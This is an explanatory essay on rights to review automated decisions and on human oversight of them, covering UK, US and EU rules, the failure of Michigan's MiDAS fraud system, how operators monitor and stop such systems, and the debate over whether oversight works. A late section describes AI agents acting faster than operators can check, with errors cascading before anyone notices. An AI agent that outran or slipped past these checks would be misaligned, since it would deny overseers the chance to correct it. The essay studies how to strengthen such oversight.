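California's rules are narrower than Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only systems that make decisions without human involvement. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US law on financial privacy. Many loan applicants will therefore get neither an opt-out nor an appeal under these regulations.

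### Three further rules in the EU

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds more specific rights to those in Article 22 of the GDPR. When a creditor's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. If the creditor refuses an application, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the decision.

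Article 22 does not cover a refusal in which a loan officer has a real part, but the Directive does, because it uses the word "involves". In an EU country, the translator could therefore still request a review under the Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The Directive sets no deadline for the review.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right only to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the person affected considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so it will probably add little for consumers who can rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

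Platform workers have the strongest of the three rights. Article 11 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive covers decisions that an automated system makes or supports. If an app suspends a courier's account, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person to discuss the facts with the courier. The courier can request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

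EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so couriers in a country that missed the deadline cannot yet enforce Article 11 directly against a platform.

The table compares the rules. Colorado has two rows because the August proposal added so much to the statute.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Reviewer's powers | Duty to give reasons |
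|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Article 22C and the draft guidance | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | One month, plus two if the request is complex or the person has made several | Can change the decision | Explanation of the original decision |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that an automated tool materially influenced | 30 days for the notice; none in the Act for the review | Can approve, modify or override, where a review is commercially reasonable | Plain description of the decision and the tool's role |
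| Colorado: August 2026 proposal | As in the Act | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to complete the review and reply | As in the Act, with independence where feasible and no automated tool | Specific reasons for the refusal and for the result of the review |
| California: section 7221(b) | Significant decision without human involvement, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Can overturn the decision | Explanation of the output and its use, on request |
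| EU: Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision about a platform worker that an automated system makes or supports | Two weeks | Platform must rectify or compensate if it infringed the worker's rights | Written reasons for serious decisions; reasoned written reply to every review request |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | None for the review | Review covers the assessment and the credit decision | Clear explanation of the assessment, on request |
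| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | None | No right to a review | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, on request |

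## The case for operators who can override or stop a system

Most rights to a review apply only when the affected person asks for one. Supporters of operator oversight worry about everyone who doesn't ask, so they want trained people to watch the system while it runs, with the power to change a result or stop the system.

Suppose 150 of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants request a review each month. If the 300 people it wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the rest, reviewers will see 15 of the 300 mistakes. Even if one in five of the 300 asked, reviewers would miss 240 mistakes.

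Some harm also lasts after a successful review. The lender could refund the translator's £35, but a family that loses its home because a benefit stopped can't get the home back by winning a review six weeks later.

A fault in the system is easier to recognise across many files than in one. A reviewer who finds a missing income figure may take it for a one-off, but an operator who has seen the same gap in a dozen files that week has good reason to suspect the software.

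### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the agency spent more than $44 million on it and hoped to save money by cutting over 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The old system required human review of fraud accusations, but MiDAS issued many accusations with no possibility of human review. The agency could add a penalty of 400 per cent, so a person accused of fraudulently claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000. It could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

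Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she earned $200 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $250 twice. A clerk who added up the two weeks would have seen that the totals matched. MiDAS classified this as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear herself.

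The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these cases by itself, and the review reversed 85 per cent of those decisions, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent seems to come from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. Only 4,955 further cases, about 7 per cent of the total, had gone through appeals. Many people could hardly have appealed in time. The state's Auditor General found that they had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016).

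The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't owed but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the $1,000, but they would not have owed the $4,000 penalty.

The agency had plenty of warning. Soon after the launch, the number of people it suspected of fraud rose to about five times the old average. The Auditor General found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings survived an appeal. The auditors published that figure in 2016, but the agency would have received the rulings as judges made them. The backlog of appeals, which probably included other disputes, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

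Managers also had a reason to leave the system running. Charette reports that income from fraud findings and fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, and that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings. The agency stopped making fraud decisions by computer alone in August 2015, after 22 months. A federal court settlement later made the change binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

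By then some of the damage was permanent. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies, and reports that some people were still failing credit checks years later. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those affected.

An operator with the authority to stop MiDAS in early 2014 could have spared most of these people. But the operator would have had to overrule their own managers, who already knew of the problem and were making money from it. Adding a person to the process was not enough either. MiDAS passed another 22,589 of the unappealed cases to an investigator, and the state later reversed 44 per cent of those findings. That is lower than the 85 per cent for cases MiDAS decided alone, but the investigators may have received a different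 mix of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those other requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

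Article 14(4) sets out what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The lender's operators would need to know that the system reads only three months of bank data.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The provider could explain the danger in its training material, though people who know about a bias can still have it.
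- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a risk score of 12, an operator has to know whether that is a 12 per cent chance of default or a place on a scale.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator who must get a manager's signature for every override would have this power only on paper.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". At the lender, unfinished applications should wait for a loan officer. A system that refused them all when it stopped would hardly be in a safe state.

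The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In either case, paragraph 4 concerns what operators are able to do and doesn't require them to override anything. A provider could satisfy it with a system whose operators never press the stop button.

Article 14(5) adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate checks can let through far fewer false matches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker simply follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten.

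The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large, because police and border agencies are presumably among the main users of such systems.

A lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a loan officer a real part in each refusal, but it can't avoid the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems this way. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because that involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

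### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so it does not set a number of operators or a minimum time per file.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

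If this rule had applied in Michigan, the agency would almost certainly have broken it by keeping MiDAS running until August 2015. A jump in accusations and a string of lost appeals would surely have been reason to think the system threatened people's rights.

A bank or other financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but it must still assign competent people to oversee the system under Article 26(2).

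### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

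| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as credit, employment and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems in general | Only once their design changes significantly after the relevant date above |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

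The treatment of older systems could matter more than the delay. If an EU lender starts using a credit system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to the system. A benefits agency with a system of the same age would have to comply by August 2030.

Deployers also lack official advice on what good oversight involves. The Omnibus provides for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties in those articles to later guidelines.

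### Signals in a single file

An operator can't study every file, so the lender needs rules for which ones to review. The most obvious candidates are files where the system's result is uncertain. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20 per cent, it could send every file between 18 and 22 per cent to an operator, since a small error in the data might change the decision.

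This rule would miss the translator, because the system found no income in three months and probably predicted with high confidence that she couldn't repay. A second rule could flag unusual inputs, such as an applicant with no income and a bank balance of several thousand pounds. A third could look for conflicts with the rest of the file. If the application form asked for her annual income, she would have entered £36,000, and a simple comparison with the system's figure of £0 would have sent her file to a person.

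The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that a system won't necessarily pass difficult cases to a person on its own, so the lender has to write these rules in advance. Because the rules can't cover problems nobody has foreseen, the lender should also send operators some randomly chosen files.

### Signals across many files

Other faults show up only in the totals. One cause is drift, a gradual change in the applicants or their data that makes the model fit them less well. If more people take up freelance work, the lender's three-month window will lead to more wrong decisions about them each year, even though the software hasn't changed. Staff can look for drift by comparing this month's applicants, refusals and defaults with those from when the lender last tested the model.

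Complaints are another signal. If reviewers reverse eight refusals in a month and five involve irregular income, someone should check the other refusals of people with irregular income. The EDPS recommends passing such feedback to operators to help them find blind spots and patterns of harm.

The lender can also track its override rate. The rate will vary from week to week by chance, so managers need to know how much variation is normal. Factories have long used control limits to judge this for defect rates.

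Suppose operators check 500 randomly chosen refusals a week and usually override 4 per cent of them, or 20. The standard deviation of the weekly rate, which measures its typical variation by chance, is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500. That comes to 0.00876, or about 0.88 percentage points. Control limits conventionally lie three standard deviations either side of the usual rate:

- Upper limit: 4% + 3 × 0.876% ≈ 6.6%, or 33.1 overrides
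- Lower limit: 4% − 3 × 0.876% ≈ 1.4%, or 6.9 overrides

The lender should therefore investigate any week in which operators override six or fewer refusals, or 34 or more. If nothing has changed, chance will produce such a week only about once in eight years, so managers have little reason to ignore one.

A week with 34 overrides may mean an update has damaged the system, or a new operator is stricter than the others. Six or fewer overrides might be good news if the provider has just fixed a fault. Otherwise, the operators may be approving outputs without really checking them. Charette gives an example from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where an automated system rated veterans' disabilities far more generously than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2 per cent of its 1.4 million ratings.

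Control limits are slow to reveal a moderate change in the override rate. If the true rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, operators will reach 34 overrides in only about one week in four, so the lender might wait a month for its first alert.

A fault that affects a small group can also go unnoticed in the total. Say 50 of the 500 files belong to self-employed applicants and overrides among them jump from two to ten. The total rises from 20 to 28, which is still within the limits. A separate chart for the self-employed would have an upper limit of about six, so ten overrides would stand out. But its lower limit would be below zero, so even zero overrides would fall within the limits and the chart could never detect rubber-stamping. Small groups need another check on whether operators are paying attention.

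Most importantly, the limits detect changes in the override rate but can't show whether the usual rate is right. Operators who steadily override 20 refusals a week are missing at least 30 of the roughly 50 that are wrong, and the chart will show nothing unusual.

### From one file to the whole system

The operator's next step depends on how far the problem seems to extend. If it seems to affect only one file, the operator can disregard the output or override it.

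The next step is to escalate cases that an operator can't settle alone or suspects are part of a pattern. The EDPS recommends a written procedure, with a tie-breaker and a route to senior management, for disagreements between two operators or between an operator and a system that reports high confidence. Without one, the easiest way to end a disagreement is to accept the system's output.

If several files have the same fault, someone with authority should suspend the system, at least for the affected group. Suspending it for everyone is safer when nobody knows the cause, but it is much more expensive because people must make the decisions by hand.

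Anyone who wants a usable stop button has to pay for people who can do the work while the system is off. The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, or 500 a working day. If 50 a day come from self-employed people and each takes a loan officer 20 minutes, suspending the system for those applications alone requires about 17 hours of work a day, or just over two full-time officers. Suspending it completely requires about 167 hours a day, or 21 officers. A lender that dismissed its loan officers when it bought the system would have to stop lending or leave a faulty system running. Michigan's plan to cut a third of its agency's staff would have created the same difficulty.

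The last and most laborious step is to re-decide past cases. Suppose the fault began with an update on 1 March and the lender suspended the system for self-employed applicants two weeks later. In those ten working days, the system would have decided about 500 of their applications. If it refused 200, staff should reopen all 200, whether or not the applicants complained. They should also check the approvals, since the same update may have led the lender to approve loans that people can't afford. Staff can re-decide a case only if they still have the data for it. In Michigan, MiDAS decided cases dating back to 2007, and a contractor found that source documents for older cases were often no longer available, according to Government Technology.

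### What operators need

Operators with the authority to override a system may still be unable to use it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support each would receive. Client advisers were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

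The EDPS checklist of May 2026 turns such lessons into questions for the EU's own institutions, though most of them would suit a private lender too. One is whether the operator's job description explicitly mentions the power to override. The EDPS also wants operators who use the "stop-the-line" power to be protected from reprisals, which is most important when the operator turns out to be wrong. If the lender stops its system for a day and finds no fault, 500 applications are late and someone will want to know who was responsible. An operator who is blamed once is unlikely to stop the system again. The EDPS wants organisations to look for the root causes of failures, such as poor alerts or unclear procedures, instead of a scapegoat.

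Operators also need enough time, so the checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one operator can check at most 48 files in an eight-hour day without a break. The lender's 500 weekly checks would take about 83 hours, more than two people can do in a normal week. If the lender assigned them all to one person, that person would have less than five minutes for each file.

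Even operators with time to spare lose concentration when almost everything they see is correct. To keep screeners alert, airport X-ray software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS suggests planting errors among automated decisions in the same way.

Planted errors would also let the lender measure how often operators catch mistakes, which its control chart can't do. Suppose staff mix 20 invented files into the month's checks, each with a refusal that is clearly wrong, and operators catch eight. They are catching about 40 per cent of obvious mistakes, and probably a smaller share of subtle ones. A manager who saw only the steady 4 per cent override rate wouldn't know this. The invented files must not affect real applicants, and they shouldn't be so numerous that operators have less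 time for real files.

The checklist also includes measures meant to preserve operators' own judgement, such as having them regularly decide some cases without the system and rotate between tasks. The EDPS also suggests recording an operator's opinion before showing the system's result, if there is time. How much these measures improve decisions is an empirical question, and sceptics think they give organisations false reassurance.

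The EDPS warns against using systems that need frequent intervention, which also limits what operators should have to do. It doesn't define "frequent", and a fixed percentage would probably be a mistake. An override rate of 4 per cent might be acceptable for loan refusals that the applicant can quickly appeal, but terrible for accusations of fraud. Still, the lender already knows that one refusal in ten is wrong. Hiring more operators to catch those mistakes makes sense while the lender repairs the three-month window, but not as a permanent substitute.

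### When agents act faster than an operator can check

All these procedures depend on a person being able to act before the damage spreads. AI agents make that harder. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as large language models or similar models connected to tools such as databases, memory and computer operating systems, so an agent can carry out a decision as well as recommend one. According to the same article, the ICO expects agents to lead to more automated decision-making and holds organisations responsible for how they use agents.

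If the lender replaced its scoring system with an agent that handled an application in five seconds, the agent would decide another 120 applications while an operator spent ten minutes on one file, and about 36 of those would be refusals. The agent might also cut the translator's limit on an existing credit card and report the refusal to a credit agency, whose data another lender uses the same afternoon. The first lender's stop button would not prevent the agency from sharing the refusal or the other lender from using it. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* mentions a warning in an EDPS podcast that errors can cascade through several decisions before anyone notices.

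Stopping is also more complicated if the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose it is moving a customer's debt from one loan to another. If an operator interrupts it after it has closed the old loan but before it has opened the new one, the customer may be worse off than if nobody had intervened. Designers then have to plan how the agent will reach the "safe state" in Article 14(4)(e), for example by making it complete both steps or undo the first.

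Adding operators would not solve the problem of speed. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She argued that a person can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall.

A better approach is to delay the consequences. The lender could let its agent decide applications all day but hold the refusal letters and credit reports until five o'clock. Staff would have time to check the day's totals and a sample of decisions, and to withdraw a bad batch before any applicant was affected. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account, the agent could prepare everything and then wait for a person's approval.

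The lender could also have software pause the agent as soon as the hourly refusal rate left its control limits, and allow only a person to restart it. The pause wouldn't depend on anyone reacting within seconds. But the person deciding whether to restart the agent would still need the time, knowledge and authority that the Polish advisers lacked, and would be under pressure to get it working again.

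Regulators have not yet decided what they will require. On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they handle agents, with accountability and automated decisions among its six themes. The answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Holding decisions for a few hours will take away some of the speed that companies bought agents for, so many may not do it until a regulator tells them to.

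## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

Michigan later reversed many of the fraud findings that MiDAS had passed to an investigator. Supporters of operator oversight might say that the investigators needed more time, authority or information. Sceptics think people are simply poor at supervising such systems, and that requiring supervision can make matters worse because everyone else then believes the system is safe.

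### What 41 policies ask people to do

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined what governments expect of the people who oversee algorithms. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child abuse and neglect. He read each one for its central principle and found three approaches:

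- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive for federal agencies, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high.
- Seven want human input to be "meaningful". The person must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

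These numbers describe Green's collection better than they describe the world's laws. He found the documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, and the American scoring tools account for ten of the fourteen in the second group.

Green argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it, a finding that doesn't depend on the proportions. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". In most of the experiments he cites, people with real discretion tended to override the system when it was right and follow it when it was wrong. None of the seven documents defined "meaningful" input. Colorado has since defined it for reviews on request, but its conditions include authority, understanding and not defaulting to the output, which closely match those Green had already examined. He thinks authority and understanding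 do little to improve decisions, and that not defaulting to the output is extremely hard to achieve.

He also sees a basic mismatch when an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging a prediction is harder than making one, especially if the system can't show how it reached the prediction.

### How a safeguard can protect a bad system

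Green's second finding is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing. The tool predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and the court's reassurance is worthless if the score does change sentences.

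The same reasoning lets an organisation promote an algorithm's strengths and still cite human review when people object to it. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, and answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person would review. The invented lender could likewise tell investors that its system is more consistent than any loan officer, and reassure the translator that a loan officer checks the refusals.

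When an AI decision goes wrong, the person who checked it is also convenient to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the software, and Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible.

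### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the crumple zone, the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The plane was soon at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct way to recover, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit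 the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators named several causes, including the system's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, it counts as the pilot's failure alone.

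Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, and she is writing about public blame more than legal liability. Still, the lender's records could easily create the same imbalance. They would show which operator approved the translator's refusal, but perhaps not who decided that three months of bank data were enough.

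### Nine jobs for one person

Human oversight can give false assurance partly because organisations seldom say what the person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might intend for a person in an algorithmic decision. The examples from the lender are invented.

| Role | Purpose | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with someone's circumstances | Counts the translator's two payments as income |
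| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts decisions after a bad update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Hears an applicant out, whatever the result |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Signs each refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something | Lets the lender tell a regulator that a person is involved |
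| Friction | Slow the system down | Approves each batch of letters before it goes out |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeps a post that a union agreement protects |
| Interface | Link users to the system | Types in answers and reads out the result |

These roles need different powers. An operator who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains refusals must understand the result but needn't be able to change it, and one who is there to take the blame doesn't need to do either. Time spent on one role also leaves less for the others. If the lender's operator spends twenty minutes hearing out one applicant, she could have checked four other files in that time at her usual speed.

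The stated purpose of catching errors can also hide the purpose of protecting jobs. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch errors. They may be right, but the argument draws attention away from another solution, requiring a better algorithm.

"Humans in the Loop" warns lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. Adding a person can also create new failures, particularly when control passes from one to the other. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, which left the driver formally in control with no time to act. The paper takes no side on whether people or machines should decide.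 It recommends that lawmakers state the person's role and then regulate the whole arrangement, including training, screens and working conditions, as American law already does for railways and nuclear reactors.

Price has since applied the argument to medicine. According to Michigan Law, where he teaches, he argues that the clinicians who are supposed to oversee medical AI are often unavailable, ineffective or both, so hospitals will need other safeguards.

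### Evidence before use

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether the algorithm should be used for this decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, he says the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely make decisions that need little judgement, while an untrustworthy one should not be used for decisions that need a lot. In mixed cases, people should decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

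The other question is whether the proposed oversight works. Green suggests testing it on members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who will do the job. The agency must also plan how to monitor them after launch.

The lender could run such a test with 400 old refusals that experienced loan officers have already examined in full. Suppose 40 were wrong, and the operators correct 16 of those but also overturn 20 of the 360 sound refusals. The lender now has 44 wrong decisions instead of 40, but without the test nobody would know this, and an override rate of 9 per cent would look diligent.

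In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people determine at a high level how a system works, and Green's proposal moves oversight towards that level.

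Private lenders don't answer to voters, so a regulator would presumably have to give the approval. The proposal also has a drawback when the existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's, as they were with Flint's water pipes. But a trial in Michigan would have cost little compared with the damage that followed. Running MiDAS on a few hundred old claims and checking the results by hand would probably have exposed the problem before anyone lost a home.

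### The defenders' four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that people can't usefully argue about whether oversight works without saying what it requires. They assume that its main aim is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly).

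Suppose one operator at the lender checks 500 of the week's 750 refusals. She can override any of them, but only a manager can suspend the system. Her screen shows the three months of bank data the system used, and she must write a report on every override.

The operator has enough power over the files she opens, but none over the other 250, of which about 25 are wrong, and she can't stop the system if an update goes wrong. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough for the person to disregard a result and report problems to the provider. The operator meets that standard if the manager listens to her.

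The operator clearly fails on knowledge. The translator's last payment arrived four days before the three-month period began, so the operator would see no income however long she studied the screen. Sterz and colleagues notice a related gap in Article 14 of the AI Act, which mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input. Here the output is easy to interpret, and the mistake comes from data the system left out.

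It is doubtful that the reviewer has enough self-control, a term that covers attention as well as free choice. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. She reads 100 files a day and about 90 of the refusals are right, so her attention may drift through no fault of her own.

The reports could weaken her intention to correct bad results, since people may leave a bad result alone if they expect to have to justify changing it. If each report takes 15 minutes, her usual 20 overrides take up five hours a week. Reporting all 50 mistakes would take twelve and a half hours and leave her little more than three minutes for each file. The lender is in effect penalising her for finding errors. Scrapping the reports might not be the best solution, since having to explain oneself can also make people more careful. The lender could ask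 for two lines instead of a full report, and ask for them on some of the refusals she upholds as well.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions, using workshops and research on job design. It argues that overseers could be more likely to have good intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying, though designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest from doing the job badly.

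According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The operator did not meet the second, so on the defenders' own theory she is not to blame for the translator being refused. If the lender blamed her anyway, she would be an example of Elish's crumple zone.

Meeting the four conditions doesn't prove that oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues say that many of the links between working conditions and effective oversight still need empirical research, and they leave open how effective oversight has to be. The lender could give its operator a full year of bank data, fewer files and shorter reports, and she might still miss half the mistakes. The lender would need a trial like Green's to find out.

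### Where the two sides part

Both sides think a person who merely signs off on results provides no protection. Green doesn't want agencies to drop human oversight, and Sterz and colleagues warn against writing it into law without a clear idea of what makes it effective. Both are interested in having operators form their own view before they see the system's answer. The EDPS's May 2026 checklist asks for some of the conditions that defenders of oversight want.

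Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues about what to assume until there is enough evidence. Both cite a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues count it among the reasons for optimism, while Green weighs it against a larger body of discouraging results and would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise. That presumption seems right for a system like MiDAS, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home. It is harder to justify for a small loan if the applicant can easily get a proper review.

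Green also argues that even perfect operators would not make it acceptable for the police to scan everyone's face, and that their success would make the practice harder to oppose. No trial could settle this objection, because it does not depend on how well operators perform.

A column in KMWorld, a trade publication, argues that if adding a person makes a system less accurate, the person should be removed. It cites research in which AI detected fake hotel reviews better alone than with human help. Green would accept a largely automated process where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement. Many loan applications may meet those conditions, but the translator's does not.

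## The case for permitting automation and limiting review

Many governments and businesses want the law to allow automated decisions by default. The lender could then automate all 10,000 of its monthly decisions without first showing that it needs to, and people like the translator would rely on notice and review for protection.

### Speed, consistency and cost

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, lists the gains that organisations and their customers hope for: quicker decisions, more consistent use of the rules, better fraud detection and more personal services. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

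Consistency helps only if the rule is sound. Two loan officers may disagree about the same file, whereas the lender's system always gives the same answer, but this also means that it refuses every freelancer whose last payment arrived slightly too early. The ICO accepts that the features that make automation attractive can also increase the harm when something goes wrong.

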